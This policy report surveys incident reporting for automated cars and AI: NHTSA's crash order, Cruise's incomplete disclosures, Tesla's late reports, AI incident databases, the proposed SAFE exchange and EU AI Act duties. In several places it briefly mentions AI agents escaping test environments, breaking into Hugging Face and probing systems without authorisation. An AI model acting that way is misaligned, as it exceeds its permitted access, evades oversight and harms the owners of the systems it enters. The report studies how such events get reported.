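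The law firm Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes the early deadlines, and Ballard Spahr (2023), another law firm, describes the five-day report. The longer deadline in the third amendment gives companies more time to establish the facts before they report, but NHTSA may now learn of a death four days later than before. Companies must still send monthly updates on serious crashes when they have important new information.

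The third amendment also removed the duty to report a driver-assistance crash whose only listed consequence was a tow. For example, the data no longer include a crash in which a car hits a barrier and has to be towed, but no air bag deploys and no one goes to hospital. Some in the industry had expected the government to repeal the whole order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about crashes that companies fail to report. In March 2026 NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years.

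### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow.

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports, about 85% of the total, and withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them, according to Lambert (2026). General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation for the electric vehicle news site Electrek, Lambert has been matching the details left in Tesla's reports, such as the city, the time and the car's speed, to local news stories about fatal crashes. Those stories had often treated the crashes as ordinary accidents.

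NASA's aviation database publishes accounts of incidents without naming the people who reported them. Tesla's crash reports name the company, but Tesla withholds nearly every narrative of what happened. It may have good reasons to keep some technical details from competitors, but it is harder to see why it needs to withhold so much when other large carmakers do not.

The narratives of Tesla's robotaxi crashes became public in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes. Anyone who had seen only the crash count would probably have blamed the software. One operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour.

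### What Cruise told the regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The fullest account of the next few weeks is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and by the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it, including senior leaders and some of the people about to brief officials. But early news stories had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact, and its executives were preoccupied with correcting them. They decided to let the video "speak for itself" when they played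 it for regulators.

| Who | What Cruise gave them at first | Did they learn of the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | No |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary without the dragging, and a video that failed to play that part; a full copy later that day | Only from the copy |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video with connection problems, and no mention of the dragging | No |
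| California Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call that left out the dragging | No |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video and a discussion of it, according to Cruise employees | Yes |

Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise* attributes the account of the telephone call to the commission.

Cruise then had to report the crash in writing, on an NHTSA form that asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which later settled the case, Cruise filed its one-day report on 3 October and its ten-day report on 11 October, and neither mentioned that the car had moved again after stopping. NHTSA found the omission by watching the video. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November.

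The DMV also had to press for the footage. On 10 October it asked for video from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise played officials a nine-minute version from six cameras, which left out the lower front views that showed the dragging most clearly. The officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

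The report omitted the information most useful for safety. Cruise could not have prevented the first driver from hitting the woman, but its software then drove off with her under the car, and other Cruise cars could have done the same. An honest report could have said that another driver caused the crash and that the Cruise car made it worse.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. This conclusion warrants caution. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that the report left out General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. It found a text message in which an employee reported hearing a colleague say that Cruise was lucky the DMV had missed the dragging, although the employee later said this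 was second-hand.

Ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the agreement within three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

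Cruise also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to two years of additional reporting. The state utilities commission fined it the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days of withholding information (Claims Journal, 2024). The three fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped testing nationwide, dismissed nine executives and laid off staff. A state can threaten a robotaxi company this way only because the company needs a permit. Carmakers do not need one to sell driver assistance, so fines matter more for them.

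### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla's receiving notice of the crash. Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others one by one. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

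In September NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which listed about 120 late reports. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, what had gone wrong with its computer systems and whether faulty communication equipment in the cars had played a part. NHTSA also said it had heard of crashes that customers had described to Tesla but Tesla might never have reported, and asked for a list.

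NHTSA replaced this letter two weeks later and dropped its request for the full list. It now asked how Tesla handled crashes it learned about from complaints and lawsuits, especially when Tesla's own data did not support the claim, and why Tesla had not reported one crash that killed four people. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data. NHTSA extended the deadline for answering by 15 days, to 21 November.

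The dispute may depend on what counts as notice. Suppose a car sends a crash signal to Tesla's servers on 1 March, a software fault keeps it from reaching any employee until 1 September, and Tesla reports the crash on 2 September. The report is about six months late if notice means that the company received the data, but on time if it means that an employee saw the data. The order's definition includes vehicle reports "from any internal or external source", which favors the stricter reading, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the date the first employee learned of certain crashes. Under the looser reading, a company could delay its reports by failing to maintain its computers.

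At the current maximum penalty, a single report filed 180 days late could cost Tesla about $5 million. Some of these reports may exist only because Tesla, like the infusion pump maker BD, went back and looked for missed incidents. That would be a reason for a lower penalty, unless Tesla had ignored a fault that it knew was causing it to miss crashes.

The inquiry was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026), and NHTSA had announced no penalty.

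### How a safer fleet can file more reports

Tesla accounts for 85% of the driver-assistance reports, but this does not show that its system is more dangerous than others. Lambert, a critic of the company's secrecy, believes that Tesla owners drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's customers. The order does not require companies to report fleet mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

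Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. If a car has a permanent data link, its maker can learn within seconds that the air bags have gone off and whether driver assistance was on. Without one, the maker may not learn of a crash unless the owner complains or sues, and it breaks no rule by failing to report a crash it does not know about.

Suppose two companies sell driver assistance. Company A's cars have data links and Company B's do not.

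| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 200 million | 50 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting threshold | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of crashes the company learns about | 90% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 90 | 10 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.45 | 0.2 |

Company A's system crashes half as often per mile, but the company files nine times as many reports. Adjusting for mileage narrows the gap, but Company A still has more than twice as many reports per mile, so its system wrongly appears more prone to crashes. A regulator would also need to estimate what share of its crashes each company reports, perhaps by sampling serious crashes from police records and checking how many the company had reported. Lambert started with crashes that Tesla had reported and matched them to news stories, a method that cannot find crashes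 Tesla did not report.

Even true crash rates would need careful comparison. Drivers may use one system mostly on motorways and another in town, where there are more junctions and pedestrians but crashes happen at lower speeds. Robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that human drivers often settle without calling the police, so comparing the companies' reports with police statistics can make robotaxis look less safe than they are.

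Trends have similar problems. Lambert finds that Tesla's count rises every year and worries about the record monthly totals. The third amendment should have reduced the count by dropping some tow-aways, so the continued rise means NHTSA is receiving more reports of the crashes that still qualify. More driving, better detection or worse software could each explain the increase. Past totals for each type of system are also unreliable, because NHTSA found that companies had sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa.

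Robotaxi crash counts are also hard to interpret without mileage. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) gives a total for about eight months of service but not the miles driven. NHTSA seems to recognize that mileage matters, since its settlement with Cruise required the company to report the miles it drove in each postal district, along with its traffic violations and software updates. The agency could ask every company for the same figures.

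The reports have been more useful for finding particular faults. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says they prompted an inquiry in October 2024 into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detected when poor visibility had impaired it and warned the driver in time. In March 2026 the agency moved to a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, 2026). Nine crashes can be enough to identify a camera problem that engineers can test. Ballard Spahr also credits the data with helping NHTSA persuade companies to make several voluntary recalls. It is unknown whether the order has reduced crashes overall, and NHTSA will struggle to find out without mileage data.

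### California's count of human takeovers

Besides reporting collisions and mileage, companies testing automated cars in California have had to tell the DMV each year how many "disengagements" they had. The state defines these as times when a car left automated mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Newspapers used a simple figure, miles per disengagement, to rank the companies.

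Companies largely decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. Suppose a test driver brakes as the car approaches a cyclist. Engineers later replay the scene in a simulator and conclude that the car would have stopped in time. One company may count the takeover anyway, while another leaves it out, and both can defend their choice.

The figure also rewards the wrong behavior. A company can improve it without falsifying anything, either by telling test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the tests more dangerous, or by driving on quiet suburban roads, where the software has less to learn. A company that sends its cars into the busiest streets and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report a worse figure than a company that does either of these things.

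The Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles for 2019, a lower rate than Waymo's 110 in about 1.45 million. Six events are too few to support a ranking, and the two companies may not have counted the same things or driven on similar roads. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise and its chief executive at the time of the 2023 crash, argued in 2020 that disengagements could not show whether a car was ready for commercial service. He had an interest in the matter, but the criticism is sound. It is more defensible to use the counts to track one company's progress, provided that it keeps its definitions, routes and instructions to drivers the same.

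Disengagement reports also cover only testing. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian was operating under a deployment permit, so it would not have appeared in them.

In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports of specified system failures and of cars that get stuck on the road. A stuck car is easier to define than a takeover needed for safety, and other road users can see it. A separate state law, in effect since July 2026, lets police officers issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, so a violation such as running a red light can be recorded even if there is no crash.

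## Public databases of AI incidents and voluntary exchange between companies

A regulator has collected reports of robotaxi failures for years, which is unusual for an AI product. For most other uses of AI, the longest public record comes from news stories. The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect these stories.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founders took the idea partly from the public catalogue in which security researchers number software flaws. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or does not qualify. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents, drawn from more than 3,000 reports. According to figures from Stanford's AI Index, cited by the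 science communication group Globaia, there were fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, so the total must have passed 1,100.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository includes public disputes as well as harmful events, and simple algorithms as well as AI. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news, group articles about the same event and classify them. It can therefore cover many more stories than a few editors could, but each one gets less human checking.

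### One scam, counted differently

Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether a source describes a specific event, whether the event would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether it caused harm or nearly did. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually fails the last test. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database records public allegations and does not independently settle every factual claim.

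Suppose a criminal uses AI to clone a man's voice, phones his mother and asks for $5,000. The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The two databases would therefore classify the call differently for some outcomes.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The mother sends the money | Incident | Incident |
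| A bank employee stops the transfer | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard |
| The voice-cloning service's own filter blocks the criminal | Usually not an incident | Hazard at most |

AIAAIC could also list the cloning service because of a public row about it, even if nobody had identified a victim.

The third row follows from a rule that an event counts as a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, that is a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. The rule excludes many routine events in which a safeguard worked, but it also excludes some early warnings, such as an AI agent that repeatedly tries and fails to break out of its test environment.

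The number of incidents also depends on how editors separate one event from the next. If the same gang telephones 200 mothers, the current guide lets editors record the campaign as one incident and also record individual calls separately, if both kinds of entry are useful and well supported. A later lawsuit or arrest does not count as a new incident. These rules are sensible for an archive, but changing them could raise or lower the annual count even if the number of scams stayed the same.

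### What news stories leave out

The rise from fewer than 100 incidents a year to 362 came after companies released large language models to the public. More harm is likely because many more people now use AI, but journalists also cover it more often, and more people know where to submit a story. Editors keep adding old incidents, so even the figures for past years are provisional. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that its totals for those years may differ from the latest counts.

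Databases built from news best record harms that are visible and interest journalists. A fake video of a president can make headlines within hours, but when a hiring program rejects qualified applicants, each may assume that someone better got the job. A wrongful benefits decision covered only by a local newspaper in Tanzania is also less likely to reach an English-speaking editor than a chatbot scandal in New York. A country's low incident count may therefore depend more on its press coverage than on how often AI causes harm there.

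Failures inside companies are even harder to find, because journalists cannot report them until someone talks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that in 2026 several AI companies disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after outside researchers had discovered them. Near misses that stay inside a company may never become public.

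The databases also don't record how much AI systems are used, so their counts can't be converted into incident rates. Abraham and colleagues found that, for self-driving cars, the AI Incident Database's monthly counts barely tracked California's mandatory reports.

### Disagreements about what happened

Even when editors agree that an event belongs in the database, they may struggle to classify it. *Lessons for Editors* examined the database's incidents and two schemes for classifying them, and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. A newspaper may report that "an algorithm" cut a disabled man's care hours without saying whether it was a machine-learning model or a spreadsheet formula. One person labeling the incident may guess, while another leaves the field blank. Both choices are defensible, but a researcher who compares the labels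 will find a disagreement that closer reading cannot resolve.

Researchers have tried to speed up the work with AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues AI risks, uses a language model to grade the severity of harm in the database's reports and assess whether each system would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The project warns users about the quality of the underlying data. A model can apply one standard to a thousand articles more consistently than a changing team of editors, but it cannot supply facts that the journalists never learned.

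There is also little agreement on how to report flaws, meaning weaknesses in an AI system that may not have hurt anyone yet. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* compares twelve flaw-reporting systems and finds that their scope, categories and anonymity policies vary widely. Someone who finds a flaw in a model used by several companies may have to describe it differently to each.

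The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 to reduce this kind of confusion. The work began with the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, which looked for common ground in the terms that different fields already used. The framework lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system's task. It resembles the minimum list of facts that Dixon and Frase wanted every report to contain. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, OECD secretary-general Mathias Cormann said in February 2026 that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most critical safety infrastructure to develop now for the most advanced AI.

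If a French regulator and a Kenyan one both used the framework, they could combine their records without first checking whether "serious" meant the same thing in each. But the framework does not require anyone to report incidents, and many of the technical criteria will stay blank for an incident known only from the news.

The databases have been more useful as collections of cases than as statistics. The AI Index uses the AI Incident Database statistically, for its annual chart. An August 2026 case study by Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, listed on the AI Incident Database blog, takes a more promising approach and matches past incidents to the uses of AI that an organisation is considering. A hospital thinking of buying transcription software, for example, can check what went wrong elsewhere. There is little evidence so far on how often organisations do this, or whether it prevents repeat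 incidents.

### What members of SAFE would have to report

Companies hold much of the information that public databases lack. On 4 August 2026, a group of companies called the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed sharing it through the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential scheme for security incidents involving AI agents. The alliance had formed a week earlier, after agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, the open-source software nonprofit that runs the alliance, published the draft for comment.

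Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would agree to report: an AI system getting into someone else's system without permission, a breach of confidential information, and an agent continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. Certain near misses would also count. A company could not excuse itself by explaining that its agent mistook a real network for a simulation.

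Cybersecurity Dive and Axios between them give the deadlines.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Reports on its progress in fixing the problem |

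If a company learns on a Thursday that its agent has broken into a supplier's server, it should tell the supplier at once and send SAFE a report by the following Wednesday. The company would also have to preserve the agent's instructions, the record of its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used. SAFE's analysts would compare the case with others and recommend ways to prevent a repeat. The public account due after 30 days is the weakest commitment, because security, legal and investigative constraints can delay it.

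The draft is about security, so it does not clearly cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself or a lending program that discriminated against women, although the news databases would cover both.

### No immunity for those who report

The drafters modelled SAFE on NASA's aviation scheme, ASRS. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent, which can see everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. But aviation keeps flight recorders separate from ASRS for good reason. ASRS collects people's own accounts, while flight recorder data go mainly to accident investigators and to airlines' own monitoring programmes. A SAFE report would combine such an account with recorded data, making it much more useful to engineers, but also to anyone suing the company.

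SAFE offers no legal protection in return. Under the draft, as quoted by the technology newsletter TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The newsletter adds that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence that members preserve. Unlike the FAA, which can waive its own penalties for pilots, an industry group cannot waive fines or prevent lawsuits against its members.

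Under Kaplow and Shavell's model, SAFE would do little to reduce what firms lose by reporting and nothing obvious to raise the chance of discovery. A firm considering only its own interests would report only the incidents that were going to come out anyway. The alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is encouraging, but the companies he was describing had not yet had to report anything embarrassing. It is also easier for a company to report an outsider's attack than to admit that its own agent was the attacker.

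The scheme's independence is another open question. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises neutral governance, in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the proposal has no neutral public body in NASA's role. He also worries that lessons will stay among members while everyone else repeats the same mistakes. He proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons by default, and not letting the company concerned decide alone whether publication is safe.

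In a comment on the article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, noted that air traffic controllers can see aircraft on radar whether or not pilots report anything, while an AI exchange would receive only what companies volunteered. Accascina replied that a common system of record was better than none. That may be true, but without some independent check, such as reports from the organisations that agents had broken into, nobody could estimate what share of incidents SAFE was receiving.

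SAFE does not appear to have started work. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described it as a request for comments. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said in October that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds more companies for the alliance. But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. If they stay out, SAFE could still learn much from businesses that use the leading models, but not what the developers see in their own tests.

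### MITRE's earlier exchange

MITRE, the contractor that pools US airlines' safety data, started a smaller exchange for AI incidents in 2024 with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, Intel, Citigroup and the hospital group HCA Healthcare. Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* explains that anyone can submit an incident online, but only trusted contributors receive the protected, anonymised data. Organisations that submit incidents are considered for membership.

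A bank that wants to know how others have been attacked has to offer something first, which gives companies a reason to contribute that SAFE's deadlines do not. The same rule keeps the data from small businesses and university researchers with nothing to trade. The scheme adds to a public collection of attack methods that MITRE already maintained, so some of the lessons can reach people outside it. Such an arrangement still has limits. Before the Washington collision, for example, accident investigators could not search the airlines' pooled data for signs of danger.

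### The case for adverse event reporting

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and two Stanford colleagues argue for a reporting system that government would run or help to run. They call it adverse event reporting, the term drug regulators use. They argue that nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use people will find for it, and that developers know much more about its failures than officials do. Officials also have little money to catch up. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

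Licensing or auditing every model would require a large staff from the start. A reporting system can begin with a form and a few analysts, and the reports direct those analysts to problems that have occurred. Such a system also leaves companies less discretion than a general duty to describe their risks, because a specific event triggers the report.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems. They recommend a narrow legal duty for the main AI developers to report severe events, while users and smaller companies could report less serious ones voluntarily. They think that starting with a broad duty would bury the agency in trivial reports, and the FDA's experience with medical devices supports this concern. Regulators could widen the duty as they learned. Dixon and Frase had proposed a similar hybrid a year earlier, but with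 less attention to the order in which to build it.

Two of their suggestions are less convincing. They want AI failures reported through existing channels where possible, so that a faulty diagnostic program would appear in the FDA's system. That avoids duplication, but the FDA's categories already fit AI badly. They also suggest that reports could show some harms to be rarer than people feared, but in hospitals a low number of reports did not mean there was little harm.

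Outside researchers need protection as well, because they often find a weakness before it hurts anyone. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers a standard flaw report, legal wording that companies could adopt to protect good-faith research, and a plan for a central organisation to pass each report to everyone affected. A developer can promise not to sue researchers who test its model, but SAFE cannot promise its members that other people won't sue them.

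### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

On 28 October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of leaders that Norway and Finland had called to follow up a joint declaration from September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after testing the pilot.

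Wong's main argument was that knowledge about the safety of the most advanced models comes mostly from their developers, although governments and businesses also see serious failures when they use the models. Many of these failures cause no harm and trigger no existing duty to report. If a clerk stopped a ministry's AI agent from deleting the wrong records, for example, the ministry could describe the event to other governments under a shared reporting scheme without waiting for the developer to do so. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* adds that participation would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial sensitivities.

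Follow-up has been modest so far. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the talks, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, had not signed the September declaration, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The pilot could work without them because it would rely on users' reports, but usually only the developer can explain why a model misbehaved.

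### Whether voluntary exchange would delay legal duties

There is some reason to suspect the industry's motives. Weatherford told the audience in Prague that politicians were discussing new AI laws and that Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies have been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight. Legislators who see two industry schemes under way may decide to put off passing a law.

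But not every company is resisting legal duties. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that in October Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported setting rules on incident reporting through legislation or regulation. He did not commit the company to a deadline, and said it contacts affected organisations once it is confident it has identified an incident. This lets OpenAI decide how much confidence it needs, a choice that a legal deadline would limit.

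Voluntary exchange would add the most information about near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that near misses would be SAFE's most valuable contribution, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. The AI Incident Database would often exclude such an event even if a journalist found it, and a law limited to severe harm would not cover it.

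A voluntary scheme is a poor substitute for a legal duty to report severe incidents, because the companies with the most to hide can stay out. Most American railway companies did not join the scheme that copied ASRS, and even the nuclear industry's private exchange relied on mandatory reports.

Because SAFE lacks legal protection, companies are less likely to tell it about embarrassing failures, but joining also doesn't exempt them from anything. Lawmakers should be wary if the alliance later asks for immunity from regulators as well as confidentiality for its reports. SAFE's deadlines might even strengthen the case for a law, since a company that can send it a first report within four business days would struggle to argue that a regulator must wait longer.

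## The legal duties to report AI incidents in the European Union and the United States

Unlike SAFE, the European and Californian reporting regimes rest on legal duties, but they differ on which failures are serious enough to report. If hackers copied one of the world's most capable AI models from its developer's servers, a European code of practice would give the developer five days to tell the EU's AI Office. California's law would apparently not require a report unless the theft led to death or injury.

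The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers or rank emergency calls. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models that can do many kinds of work. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model, the firm may have the first duty and the developer the second.

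### Four kinds of harm

Both duties use the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
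- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, explains how severe each type of harm from a high-risk system must be to be reportable. An injury that puts someone in hospital can count as serious harm to health. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, it destroys unrecoverable patient records or a power substation that would take years to replace. Property damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose and should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

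The Act itself does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious before providers must report it, but the draft guidance adds that condition. Under the guidance, providers would report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. They would have to report a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, but probably not one that wrongly rejects a single applicant.

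The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action, and the FDA's trouble with millions of device reports suggests that the risk is real. But under the draft, a provider has to report discrimination only after it finds a pattern, and it will not find one if it never compares its rejections across ethnic groups.

The list also leaves out near misses. If a program that controls a power grid is about to black out a city and an engineer overrides it in time, Article 73 does not require a report. American makers of medical devices, by contrast, have to report many near misses.

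### When the clock starts

AI systems often cause harm through a person who relies on them. In one of the draft guidance's examples, a program misreads a medical scan, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis as a result, and the patient is harmed. The program indirectly led to the harm, and the doctor's decision does not excuse the provider from reporting it. The test is whether the harm would probably have happened without the malfunction. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors, unless those errors were a kind of misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

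Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. That limit drops to ten days for a death, and to two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure or for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", meaning one that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries.

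Suppose a new system for ranking emergency calls goes on sale in 2028. It gives a heart attack low priority, the ambulance comes late, and the patient survives with brain damage. On 3 March, the ambulance service realises that the ranking was probably the cause. Under the draft guidance, it should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider's engineers confirm the mistake on 8 March, the report is due at once. If they are still unsure, it is due by 18 March at the latest, and the provider can send an incomplete report first. If the patient had died, the provider would have to report as soon as it suspected that its system was the cause, and by 13 March at the latest.

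The outer limit is meant to stop a provider from delaying its report by investigating slowly. It may not always work, because an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows about the late ambulance but has not looked at the ranking could argue that it was not yet aware of a serious incident. Tesla's late crash reports raise a similar question about what counts as notice to a company. The draft guidance does not settle this, and one passage counts the 15 days only from when the provider becomes aware, although the Act also mentions the user's awareness.

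After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, for example by overwriting training data or editing log files. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall.

So the company investigates its own failure under the regulator's supervision, and nobody has the independent role that the NTSB has in aviation. The draft guidance lists early warning, accountability and public trust among the duty's purposes. The duty therefore combines learning and accountability in one reporting channel, a combination Wei and Heim found to be rare.

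### Products with their own rules

Providers will report many failures of high-risk AI to other regulators. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a provider would normally report a misread scan under the EU's device rules. Similar limits apply to banks and to operators of electricity, water and transport networks that already report incidents under equivalent laws. Article 73 does not cover AI in cars and aircraft.

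This saves companies from reporting one event twice, but it also scatters the evidence. If the same underlying model contributes to a misdiagnosis, a wrongly refused loan and a factory accident, the reports may go to three authorities under three sets of definitions. National authorities must immediately pass Article 73 reports to the Commission, but this gives the Commission only the incidents that Article 73 covers.

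Some providers will report incidents directly to the AI Office. A regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act to make the AI Office the supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a high-risk hiring tool based on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office, which would forward the information to a national authority. A start-up selling a similar tool based on OpenAI's model would report to the national authority instead.

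### A duty that binds almost nobody yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the August date the same way.

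In practice, the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems seems to have no effect until the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk start to apply. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The Commission does not appear to have said publicly how it reconciles the start date of the reporting duty with these later dates.

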